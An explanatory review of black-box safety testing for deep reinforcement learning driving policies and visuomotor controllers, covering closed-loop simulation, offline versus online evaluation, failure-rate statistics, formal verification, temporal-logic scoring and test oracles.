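# Black-box safety testing of deep reinforcement learning driving policies and visuomotor networks

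## What learned controllers are and what a black-box test does

A learned controller, also called a policy, is a neural network that turns observations into actions. Its inputs are numbers that describe the surroundings, such as speeds, distances or camera pixels, and its outputs are numbers that control a machine, such as a steering angle or a braking force. Engineers choose the network's structure and a training procedure, and training sets the network's internal numbers, called weights, so no one writes the controller's rules by hand. Black-box safety testing is a way to find when a controller fails without reading its weights. A tester runs the controller in a simulator, varies the simulated surroundings and records what happens.

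### A function inside a loop

A controller is a mathematical function, and it can be small. In *Self-Improving Safety Performance of Reinforcement Learning Based Driving with Black-Box Verification Algorithms*, Dagdanov, Durmus and Ure (2022) trained a network to follow another car along a straight highway. The network receives five numbers: its own car's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), the distance to the car ahead, and the difference in speed between the cars. It returns one number between −1 and +1. Positive values open the throttle and negative values press the brake. Between the input and output are two layers of 64 units, giving the network about 4,600 weights.

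Anyone with the weights could compute what this function returns for a given set of five numbers. But the controller runs repeatedly in a closed loop, meaning that each action changes what it observes next. If the network brakes a little late, the gap shrinks, and the next observation includes the smaller gap. Whether the car crashes depends on a long run of outputs and on what the other driver does meanwhile, so a single output is seldom clearly safe or unsafe.

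Such a loop is usually described as a Markov decision process. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) defines this by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. At each time step, the world is in some state s and the controller takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the reward function scores the step. Many versions, including the one in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026), add a discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to what comes next. Real observations leave some of this information out. For example, a single photograph of a road does not show how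 fast the cars in it are moving.

### Copying an expert, or trial and error

In imitation learning, engineers record an expert, often a human driver, and adjust the weights until the network's action matches the expert's for each recorded observation. The known weakness is drift, in which a small error can soon lead the network into situations that its training data never covered. Good drivers stay in their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of a car halfway onto the verge. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (Zhang, Liniger and colleagues, 2021) discusses this problem, called covariate shift, and a remedy in which the network drives and the expert labels each moment with the action the expert would have taken. Humans find this labelling hard, which is one reason to use an automated expert.

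Reinforcement learning needs no examples of correct actions. The network acts, the reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to a higher total reward more probable. The designer therefore has to specify the desired behaviour through the reward. Dagdanov and colleagues built their reward around the time gap, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. A gap between 0.8 and 2 seconds adds its value to the reward, a longer gap subtracts its value, and a shorter gap subtracts one divided by its value. Other terms reward speed and penalise jerk, and a collision subtracts 10 points and ends the run.

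At 30 metres per second, following at 45 metres leaves a gap of 1.5 seconds and scores 1.5 points per step. Following at 15 metres leaves half a second and scores −2, while following at 90 metres leaves three seconds and scores −3. This term alone therefore penalises a very cautious follower more than a tailgater, and the collision penalty has to offset this. The training procedure has no step that would flag the imbalance.

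### Two larger examples: city streets and a taxiway

The car-following network is the simplest of three controllers that recur below. Roach, which Zhang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, is much larger, with about 1.53 million weights, and drives through whole simulated towns in CARLA, an open-source urban driving simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the simulator in *CARLA* and used it to compare a pipeline of separate modules, a network trained by imitation and a network trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning network performed worst. Four years later, Roach drove at least as well on most measures as the hand-written expert that its makers tuned for comparison.

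Roach's main input is a map from above, 192 by 192 pixels at five pixels to the metre, with layers for the drivable road, the intended route, lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs. The simulator draws this map from its own records, so everything on it is in the right place. Roach also receives six numbers describing the state of its own car, but no camera images. It outputs steering and acceleration ten times a second.

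The map's design also brings the network's input closer to the Markov ideal. Its traffic layers include four snapshots from the last second and a half, so a network can work out who is moving and in which direction. A stop sign disappears from the map once the car has fully stopped, so the network needs no memory of the stop.

Training Roach took 10 million steps, roughly a week on one rented machine. The reward favoured a desired speed and penalised distance from the centre of the lane, a misaligned heading and abrupt changes of steering. A run ended with a penalty after a collision, a red light or stop sign offence, a deviation of more than 3.5 metres from the route, or 90 seconds at a standstill. A hand-written obstacle detector set the desired speed. It counted cars in neighbouring lanes as obstacles on multi-lane freeways, so Roach learned to slow down for them. Zhang and colleagues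 then used Roach as the expert for a second network, which learned by imitation to drive from one camera image. The second network is an end-to-end controller, meaning that a single network turns sensor input into actions. Roach does not quite fit this definition because it is given a perfect map.

The third controller is a visuomotor network, whose main input is images and whose output is movement. Julian and colleagues trained it to keep a Cessna 208B in the middle of a taxiway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A camera on the right wing takes a picture once a second, and software crops it and shrinks it to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The network computes a rudder command from those 128 numbers. It has fewer than 800 weights, by a count of its layers.

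Julian and colleagues' network learned from labelled images, rather than by trial and error or by copying a pilot. It estimated the aircraft's distance d from the centreline and its heading angle θ, and a fixed formula, 0.015d + 0.008θ, turned the estimates into a rudder command. Because the formula is linear, Julian and colleagues could fold it into the network's last layer. In Boeing's TaxiNet, the subject of *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), a network estimates the position and a separate, hand-written controller steers. This difference doesn't matter to a black-box tester, who tests the controller and everything else inside the box as one system.

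### Where end-to-end controllers drive now

End-to-end driving systems are already in commercial use. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page of evidence for European regulators, describes a neural network at the core of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that learns to imitate good human driving and relies mainly on eight cameras. Owners have driven more than 10.5 billion kilometres with it active, by Tesla's count, though an attentive human must supervise throughout. A filing by Tesla (2026) gives 1.48 million active subscriptions for the second quarter of 2026, and Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026) reports 1.75 million for the third, with the system available in nine EU countries. The British company Wayve sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers. According to Just Auto, Nissan plans to put it into mass-produced cars, starting in Japan in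 fiscal 2027, and Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, describes plans for a robotaxi service with Uber in London in 2026. The chipmaker Nvidia combines a learned model with a conventional driving system. According to 日経ビジネス's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry conference, engineers compress Nvidia's 34-billion-parameter model Alpamayo 2 Super to about 2 billion parameters for use in a car. The two systems run side by side, and an arbitration layer chooses between the paths they propose.

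### One test, step by step

A black-box test of any of these systems adds an outer loop around the controller's own control loop. The tester chooses a scenario, runs the simulator, scores the run and chooses the next scenario.

A scenario for the car-following network consists of four numbers: the follower's starting speed, the starting distance between the cars, the leader's starting speed and the leader's target speed. For example, the follower might start at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a leader that is slowing from 25 to 12 metres per second. The lead car is driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following behaviour. The simulator places the two cars, computes the five observations and passes them to the network. The network returns a pedal position, the simulator moves both cars forward by one time step, and this repeats until the run ends.

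The test then scores the run. Dagdanov and colleagues compute the time to collision, which is the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed, at every step where the follower is faster. A 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives 3 seconds. They use the smallest value from the run as a safety measure, which falls as danger rises. A separate rule, the oracle, decides whether the run counts as a failure. In their tests of Roach, Kang and colleagues count a crash if the car collides or has not reached its destination within 200 steps. A graded measure helps because a verdict of crash or no crash can't guide a search until it finds the first crash.

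The next scenario can be drawn at random, taken from a grid of evenly spaced values, or chosen by an algorithm that uses the scores so far to guess which scenarios are dangerous. A grid is practical only when few numbers vary. Ten values for each of four numbers make 10,000 runs, which is feasible. Kang and colleagues describe a CARLA scenario for Roach with 66 numbers, covering the route, the weather, Roach's own starting state and the positions of other vehicles. They vary 63 of these numbers, so a grid with ten values for each would take 10⁶³ runs.

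Some tests also intervene during a run. Julian and colleagues alter the taxiing network's input image at each step. This requires only four simulator commands, none of which requires access to the controller's weights: load a state, advance one step under a given disturbance, report whether the run is over, and report whether it ended in failure.

### Three different questions

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks for which testers may use this loop. In its notation, x is everything the tester varies during a run, f(x) is the resulting course of events, and ψ is the safety requirement, for example that the cars never touch.

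Falsification is a search for any x such that f(x) violates ψ, and one crash is enough. For the car-following network, a search might return a start 10 metres behind the leader with the follower travelling 20 metres per second faster. This violates the requirement but reveals almost nothing about the network. If braking is limited to 4 metres per second squared, the follower needs 50 metres to lose that much speed, so no controller could have avoided the crash.

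To find the most likely failure, testers maximise p(x) over all scenarios x that end in failure. The base distribution p models how often each scenario occurs in ordinary operation, and testers build it from expert judgement or recorded data. Hardly anyone starts following a car from 10 metres at such a closing speed, so p(x) is very low for that crash. It would be far higher for a crash that starts at an everyday distance, when the car ahead brakes firmly for a queue, and that crash points to something an engineer might fix.

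Failure-rate estimation measures the probability that a scenario drawn from the base distribution ends in failure. Corso and colleagues write this probability as the average P_fail = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}], where the bracketed term is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. Naive Monte Carlo estimates it by drawing scenarios at random and counting failures, so 3 collisions in 10,000 car-following scenarios give an estimate of 0.03 percent. A regulator or an insurer would care most about this number, but errors in the base distribution carry over to it. Falsification does not require a base distribution.

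### What the tester may look at

White-box methods use information from inside the system. Some use gradients, which measure how much the network's output changes when an input changes slightly. An attacker can use gradients to compute which pixels to alter, and in which direction, to push the rudder furthest to one side. A black-box tester has to find those changes by trial and error. Kang and colleagues nevertheless describe white-box attacks on reinforcement learning agents as usually time-consuming, and consider fuzzing (generating many varied test inputs, usually with little or no inside information) easier to transfer from one controller to another.

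Formal verification, also white-box, aims at proof. For a single image, a verification tool can prove that no change of at most δ to each pixel will move the output by ε or more, or find an image that disproves it. Julian and colleagues point out that this proves little about a closed loop, because an aircraft leaves the taxiway through many small errors in succession. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tries to prove a harder claim about a controller for the same kind of aircraft, that it will never leave the runway and will always return towards the centre. Sampling can raise confidence as more runs pass without a failure, but it cannot provide such a guarantee, because an untried scenario may still end in one.

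Corso and colleagues note that verification can prove properties of small networks, but that networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for it. They count a system as a black box if its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, so a company with access to every weight of its driving network may still have to test it as a black box. Outside testers may know even less. When Boeing gave TaxiNet to a team at Berkeley, it did not describe the training images, so the testers did not know in advance where the gaps might be.

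Many methods fall between black-box and white-box access. Julian and colleagues treat the flight simulator as a black box, but at each step they call a verification tool, Marabou, which uses the network's weights to find the image disturbance that shifts the rudder most. Their search then only has to choose how large the disturbance is and which way it shifts the rudder, instead of choosing 128 separate pixel changes.

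## Why trained controllers are hard to characterise

Even a tester with access to all of a controller's weights cannot tell from them how it will drive. The network contains no rules to inspect, and its small errors can build up over a run. Failures are hard to find by testing because a good controller seldom fails and there are too many possible scenarios to list. Mathematical proof has worked mainly for small networks in narrow settings. Solving any one of these problems would not solve the others.

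### No rules to read

If a hand-written controller brakes whenever the time gap falls below one second, a reviewer can find that rule in the code, question the number and test just above and just below it. A network has no line of code that sets such a threshold, because training spreads the response to a short gap over thousands of weights, most of which also affect the response to everything else.

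This also makes it harder to choose tests. The reviewer of the hand-written rule knows that its behaviour changes at one second, but nobody knows in advance where a network's behaviour changes, and a safe action for one observation does not guarantee a safe action for a similar one. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues tested this on a controller trained by reinforcement learning to park a simulated Audi. Its main input is 61 distance readings from a laser scanner on the roof, and it parks successfully in 96 percent of attempts. They took one moment from each of three successful attempts and defined two dangerous responses to each, such as near-full throttle with a sharp left turn when there is a car on either side of the parking space. With the original readings, the network gave none of the six responses.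 They then added random noise to the readings, 1,000 times per test. In one test, 11 percent of the noisy versions led to the dangerous response.

With heavier noise the car often stayed still, although no one had trained it to. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the controller learned from collision penalties during training to move only when it was safe. They may be right, but the heaviest noise also pushed many readings outside the training range, where the network's output could be harmless by chance. Inspecting the weights does not reveal which explanation is correct.

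### Small errors build up

The easiest way to test a camera-based controller is to feed it recorded images, compare its steering with the human driver's at each moment, and average the difference. This is called offline or open-loop evaluation, because the network's output has no effect on the next image. In closed-loop evaluation, the output affects what the camera sees next, so an error that looks negligible on one image can matter a great deal if it persists.

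*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* models the taxiing Cessna as rolling at 5 metres per second, with 5 metres between its front and back wheels. If the aircraft starts on the centreline and its steering angle stays 1 degree off, it turns by about 1 degree every second. After ten seconds it is more than 4 metres off its line, and shortly after 15 seconds it crosses the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centre. A 1-degree error that switched sides with every image would have the same average size when measured offline, but it would barely move the aircraft off its line because left and right would cancel out.

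Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well a network's offline score on recorded expert driving predicts how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, varying the network depth, the training procedure and the amount of training data (12 minutes to 80 hours). An automated expert handled the throttle and brake. Each network attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from the training data. The correlation between squared steering error and the share of completed trips had a magnitude of only 0.39. Two networks had the same steering error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4 percent of its trips and the other 56 percent.

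Codevilla and colleagues calculated the 0.39 correlation after leaving out the half of the networks with the worst offline scores, and narrowing the range in this way tends to weaken a correlation. The figure therefore describes how well the offline score separates decent networks from one another. The score may be better at identifying very poor networks, but an engineer choosing a network to deploy is usually choosing among decent ones.

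The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two side cameras, each turned 30 degrees from the direction of travel. A side camera's image resembles what the front camera would show if the car were pointing the wrong way, so the score covers some of the situations a controller has to recover from. With the front camera alone, changing the formula to count how often the network confused left, straight and right raised the correlation to 0.65. Adding up errors over successive moments, which ought to capture drift, did no better than the plain absolute error at 0.61.

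Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, compared offline and closed-loop tests by their pass and fail verdicts rather than by correlation. They tested two public steering networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios generated in a commercial simulator. A network passed offline if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and in closed loop if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. Autumn passed offline but failed in closed loop in 22 of the 50 scenarios, and Chauffeur did so in 17. In one of these runs, the steering error was below 1 degree on every image, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane's centre.

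Neither network failed offline and then passed in closed loop. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that offline testing is the more optimistic method, but their experiment could rarely have shown the opposite. Autumn failed 46 of the 50 closed-loop runs and Chauffeur failed 41, leaving only 4 and 9 runs in which the offline test could have been stricter. Both networks were trained on less than half an hour of real driving, and the scenarios included rain, snow and fog.

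They also found that every large offline error went with a serious violation in closed loop, and the extended study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), found the same. An offline test can therefore reject a bad controller with less effort than a closed-loop test, but it cannot confirm that a controller is good. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares offline testing to unit testing, in which programmers check a part of the software before they assemble the whole.

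Newer end-to-end systems show the same pattern. *DriveE2E* (2025) covers five that output a planned path. VAD's paths came closest to the recorded ones, but UniAD drove best, completing 47 percent of its closed-loop runs. The system with the largest path error also drove worst. Offline scores can mislead partly because they can penalise good driving. If the human overtook a parked van and the network would have waited behind it, both choices may be safe, but the wait counts as an error. Some newer offline scores measure the safety of the planned path, not just its distance from the human's. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, these scores seem to track closed-loop driving better but still sometimes rank systems in the wrong order.

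*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports one clear exception. It compares 16 networks that only locate objects and leave the driving to other modules, and all its offline measures correlated strongly with driving results. Offline testing thus seems to work better for a component than for a network that steers.

### Good controllers seldom fail

Closed-loop runs avoid these problems, but a tester may need a very large number of them. If a controller fails with probability p in each run, and the tester draws runs independently from the base distribution, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester can rule out a given p with 95 percent confidence if this probability is at most 5 percent. For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to exp(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn reaches about 3. After n runs without a failure, the tester can therefore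 claim a failure rate below about 3/n.

Showing that a controller fails less than once in 100,000 runs therefore takes about 300,000 runs without a failure, or 208 days at one minute each. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs roughly 474,000 runs in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim.

Measuring the rate, as opposed to bounding it, costs more. Each run counts as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which gives it a variance of p(1 − p). The average over N runs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error e = √((1 − p)/(pN)), and solving for N gives the formula in Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*:

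N ≈ (1 − p) / (p e²)

For p = 0.00001 and a relative error of 10 percent, N is about 10 million runs, enough to expect 1/e² failures, here 100. The 10 percent is one standard deviation, so about a third of such estimates would be off by more than that. Getting within 10 percent 95 percent of the time takes nearly four times as many runs.

| True failure rate | Clean runs needed to show a lower rate (95% confidence) | Runs needed to measure it to within 10% (one standard deviation) |
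|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 (2 days) | 100,000 (69 days) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (208 days) | 10 million (19 years) |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million (57 years) | 1 billion (1,900 years) |

These times assume one simulator and one minute per run. A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish the 208 days of work in five hours. However, Norden and colleagues note that companies update driving software regularly and need tests that keep pace, perhaps daily. Strictly speaking, each update creates a new controller, so the count of clean runs starts again. Road testing is far slower. Norden and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating safety this way would take hundreds of millions of miles, and in some cases hundreds of billions.

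In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained five controllers to keep a simulated humanoid standing. The least reliable fell about once in 60,000 runs and the median one about once in 110,000. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the median controller fall once, a tester would need over 300,000 random runs, more than the controller needed for training, so a test of ordinary length would probably have found no falls.

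Rare failures also make it hard to choose between controllers. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid controller, saved at intervals during training, and tried to pick the most reliable by random testing. Of the 50, 36 never failed, so the test gave no basis for choosing among them. Average reward is a poor substitute. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) found in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* that two racing networks with nearly the same average reward can differ in how often they do very badly.

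### Too many scenarios to write down

Testers can also write scenarios by hand, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van or a car that cuts in on a motorway. These can draw on real crashes, but they cover very few of the possible scenarios. Kang and colleagues vary 63 numbers for Roach, and even two values for each would give about 9 × 10¹⁸ scenarios.

The 3/n rule holds however many variables this space has, as long as the tester draws scenarios at random from the base distribution. A hand-written list is not a random draw, so a controller that passes every test on it may have a failure rate of one in a million or one in a hundred, and the tester cannot tell which from the result. In one car-following study, ten hours of manual tests found no collision. Even if those tests had been 600 random one-minute runs, they would only have shown a failure rate below 0.5 percent.

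Norden and colleagues warn that engineers who reuse a small, fixed set of test cases tend to end up with a controller that fits those cases, and that passing them guarantees nothing about other situations. Fuzzing covers more situations, but they see no obvious way to turn its results into a statistical claim about ordinary driving. It also doesn't weight variations by how likely they are in real traffic.

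Recorded test data can be just as narrow. The test set for Autumn and Chauffeur contains 5,614 images, which at 20 images a second make up a single video of less than five minutes, all of it in sunshine. A test set this narrow can miss failures in other conditions. One network trained by Codevilla and colleagues completed 84 percent of its trips in clear weather in the town where it had learned to drive, but only 4 percent in a second town in light rain at sunset.

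### What a proof covers

Formal verification aims to avoid sampling. The tester specifies a set X of inputs, which can be infinite, and a set Y of forbidden outputs. A verification tool then tries either to prove that no input in X produces an output in Y, or to find an input that does.

Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. For any fixed combination of units passing on numbers and units giving zero, the whole network is a linear function, which a computer can check exactly. But a network with 32 such units can have up to 4 billion combinations, and each further unit doubles that limit. Tools can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but Norden and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard for most modern networks of this kind. No known method prevents the work from growing extremely fast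 with network size in the worst cases.

Much of the research on image networks has concerned robustness to small pixel changes around a single image. A proof of such robustness cannot rule out the Cessna's drift, because the small steering errors it permits can all be in the same direction. It also does not show that the steering for the original image was right. A shadow or a skid mark can also change some pixels by much more than the proof allows.

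A closed-loop proof has to cover every possible course of events. For the taxiing aircraft, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* divided all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells and used a tool to compute the full range of steering commands the network could give in each one. It then used equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated this step to find where the aircraft could end up.

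This method cannot work on images directly, because even two brightness levels for each of the 128 pixels would give more than 10³⁸ cells. The team therefore trained a second network, a generator, which takes the aircraft's position and heading plus two extra numbers and produces a realistic runway image. Joining the generator to the controller gave a single network with four inputs, which the tool could handle. The team proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it, as long as its heading is reasonably straight, and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. The result was inconclusive when the aircraft started near the edge and pointed outwards.

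The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, and the generator learned from 10,000 images of one 200-metre stretch of runway. The team checked how closely it could reproduce those images, but that check does not cover scenes unlike them. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

Bellotti and colleagues used Marabou to rule out their six dangerous responses for the parking controller, but in the tests without noise, the set X was a single recorded input each time. They leave ranges of inputs to future work. A network gives only one output for one input, so running it once would have answered the same question. Norden and colleagues argue that a driving policy can never be completely safe in all scenarios, because another driver can cause a crash that no controller could prevent. A safety proof for driving in traffic therefore has to exclude some crashes,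 and someone must first decide which ones.

Even a sound closed-loop proof does not cover inputs just outside X. Sinha and colleagues showed this with MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car earns 100 points for reaching the top and loses a little for the power it uses. Ivanov and colleagues had built a network with only 337 parameters and proved that it always scores more than 90 from a certain range of starting positions, provided the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues kept the same positions but gave the car a small random starting velocity, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 0.0001. In 50 million simulated runs, the score fell to 90 or below about once in every 62,500 runs.

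The proof was correct, but its set X contained only starts at zero velocity. A failure here meant a low score rather than a crash, though a proof about collisions could have the same gap. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem too, because 10,000 random runs would have had an 85 percent chance of producing no failures.

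## Defining scenarios, failures and fault

Before a search starts, the tester has to decide what to vary, how to score a run, which runs count as failures, and whether to leave out crashes that no driver could have avoided. These choices can change whether a controller passes or fails, even in the same run.

### What the tester varies

One option is to fix the whole scenario at the start, as Kang and colleagues do with their 66-number CARLA scenarios, and then let the simulator run without further interference. They also test controllers on MountainCar, where a scenario consists only of the car's starting position and velocity. Even here some combinations make no useful test, such as a car at rest on the valley floor, so Kang and colleagues vary only the position.

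The tester can also intervene at every time step. *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies* (Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden, 2020) lets an adversary set the lead car's acceleration every 40 milliseconds for up to five minutes, so one run can contain up to 7,500 choices. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) tests a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each step, the tester chooses six numbers for every pedestrian, two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity.

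Disturbances applied at each step can produce events that a starting configuration cannot specify directly, such as a lead vehicle braking just as the follower speeds up. They also make the space of possible runs far larger. When the disturbances include measurement errors, a crash does not necessarily show a weakness in the controller, because the controller may have responded sensibly to false information. Kuutti and colleagues leave the controller's observations unchanged, and argue that every collision they find therefore shows a weakness in the controller.

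*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that handles both kinds of input. Simulators for reinforcement learning usually offer two commands, one that resets the world for a new run and one that advances it by a step. Gimitest wraps the tester's own code around both. In a spacecraft-landing task, for example, the code could choose the starting altitude and fuel at each reset, or distort the altitude reading at each step. This is useful because most of these simulators have no built-in way to set the starting conditions.

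### Scoring a run

Three safety measures are common in car-following tests. Time headway, the time gap that Dagdanov and colleagues used in their reward, is the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's speed. Time to collision is the same distance divided by the closing speed. Minimum distance is the smallest distance between the two cars during the run.

Suppose a follower drives at 30 metres per second, 40 metres behind a leader that drives at a constant 20. The time headway is 40/30, or 1.3 seconds, and the time to collision is 40/10, or 4 seconds. The follower keeps its speed for one second, which shrinks the gap to 30 metres, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared until the speeds match. The gap shrinks by another 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres during braking, so the minimum distance is 17.5 metres. Time to collision reaches its minimum of 3 seconds when braking starts.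 Time headway keeps falling for a while after that, to a minimum of about 0.8 seconds.

In this run the three measures roughly agree that the approach was close but under control. They can also disagree:

| Situation | Distance | Time headway | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following at 30 m/s, leader also at 30 m/s | 6 m | 0.2 s | none, the gap is not closing |
| Approaching a stationary queue at 30 m/s | 90 m | 3 s | 3 s |
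| Creeping towards a parked car at 1 m/s | 2 m | 2 s | 2 s |

Time to collision does not flag the tailgater in the first row. The second row looks comfortable by time headway, since the controllers that Kuutti and colleagues tested aim for 2 seconds, but a car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 of those 90 metres to stop. Minimum distance makes the harmless parking manoeuvre look like the most dangerous of the three. A search guided by one of these scores will tend to miss the dangers that the score does not measure.

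### Requirements that involve time

Some requirements depend on more than a single smallest value. For example, a tester might accept a short gap if the car quickly widens it. The survey by Corso and colleagues recommends writing such requirements in a formal language, which is less ambiguous than English and lets a computer score them. The usual choice is signal temporal logic, which combines inequalities about measured quantities with operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"), each with an optional time interval.

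The requirement that the gap d stays above 5 metres for the first five seconds becomes

□[0,5] (d > 5)

The robustness of a run, written ρ, measures by how much the run satisfies the formula. For d > 5 the margin at any moment is d − 5, and "always" takes the smallest margin in the interval. Here is a short run with one reading per second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
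| Gap d (m) | 20 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Margin d − 5 (m) | 15 | 9 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 4 |

The smallest margin is −2, so ρ = −2 and the run breaks the requirement by 2 metres. If the smallest gap had been 6 metres, ρ would have been +1 and the run would have passed narrowly. A search can use such differences in ρ to move from safe runs towards failing ones.

"Eventually" takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. The formula □[0,3] ◇[0,2] (d > 5) allows the gap to drop to 5 metres or less, provided that at every moment in the first three seconds it exceeds 5 metres either then or within the next two seconds. In the run above, the largest margins in the four two-second windows are 15, 9, 3 and 4. The smallest of these is 3, so the run passes with ρ = +3, although it failed the strict requirement.

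Robustness has drawbacks as a guide. Corso and colleagues' survey warns that quantities with large values can dominate the score. Its example is two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either separation is enough, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of the two margins. For aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally and at the same height, it is 1,500 feet, and the lack of vertical separation doesn't affect it. Rescaling the quantities helps, but the tester has to know their ranges in advance. Robustness can also change abruptly from one scenario to the next, because it depends on a single worst moment, which can shift. And the score covers only recorded moments, so it misses any dip between them.

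### Which runs count as failures

A collision is the most obvious oracle. For lane keeping and taxiing, testers usually set a maximum distance from the centreline. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, used a limit of about a metre for Autumn and Chauffeur.

Kang and colleagues set a 200-step limit for Roach, under which a car that waits behind a broken-down lorry until time runs out counts the same as one that hits a pedestrian. But the limit also lets a single run disprove the claim that the car will eventually arrive. Without a limit, no finite run could disprove it, because the car might still arrive later.

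Another oracle uses the reward from training. AgentFuzz, which Kang and colleagues review, labels a run as failed if its total reward falls below a threshold. This saves the tester from writing a new rule, but any flaw in the reward carries over to the test. Under the time-gap and collision terms that Dagdanov and colleagues used, a car that follows three seconds behind its leader for 100 steps loses 300 points, while one that tailgates at half a second for ten steps and then crashes loses 30. On these two terms alone, a threshold between those totals would fail the cautious car and pass the one that crashed.

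### Comparing two related runs

When the correct output is unknown, testers can use metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) illustrates it with a program that computes factorials. A tester who does not know the factorial of 20 can still check that the program's answer for 21 is 21 times its answer for 20. If it isn't, at least one of the answers is wrong.

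*DeepTest* (2017), an early application to driving, assumes that a steering angle should barely change when rain or blur alters the camera image. Deciding how much change to allow is difficult because a strict limit flags harmless differences and a loose one misses real errors. As a compromise, *DeepTest* lets the error on altered images reach a set multiple of the network's error on the originals.

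These relations compare single outputs, so, like offline tests, they may not show whether the car would crash. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) instead compare whole runs, on the principle that a controller that solves a harder version of a scenario should also solve an easier one. They applied this to three simple games. In one, Highway, a car must get through two lanes of traffic in which the other cars never change lane or speed.

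Removing a car ahead makes a Highway scenario easier, because any series of moves that avoided all the cars also avoids the ones that remain. If the controller crashes without the extra car but not with it, the crash was avoidable, since the moves from the harder run would have prevented it. Starting from a scenario that ended in a crash, the test adds a car at a safe distance and runs the controller again with the same random events. It tries up to 500 variations, stopping when the controller completes one without crashing.

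Highway is small enough for Eniser and colleagues to compute exactly which crashes were avoidable. Over eight repetitions, an average of 79.8 crashes were avoidable, and the metamorphic test identified 71.2 of them. A simpler rule, that the controller should not change its decision when the scenario gets easier, identified 40.3. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing game, at least half of the controller's failures were unavoidable, so an oracle that counted every failure as the controller's fault would have been wrong at least half the time.

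A move that leads to a crash under one fixed set of random events may still be the best choice on average. Eniser and colleagues therefore also compared failure probabilities, and identified 553.2 of 588.7 scenarios in which the controller fails more often than it has to. But they estimated each probability from only 50 runs and compared it with up to 500 variations, so some variations could look safer by chance. They leave proper statistical bounds to future work.

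The method is inconclusive when the controller crashes in every version tested. It also works only if the easier version really is easier. That is certain in Highway, but when other cars react to the traffic around them, removing one may let the car behind it speed up and close a gap the controller needed. Eniser and colleagues designed their changes by hand. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) automates this step, but for classical planning problems, which are very different from driving in traffic.

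### Crashes that no driver could avoid

A search that is rewarded for finding crashes can return ones that give engineers nothing to fix. Corso, Du and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely failures, often found crashes in which a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. Kuutti and colleagues criticize earlier work with the method for the same reason.

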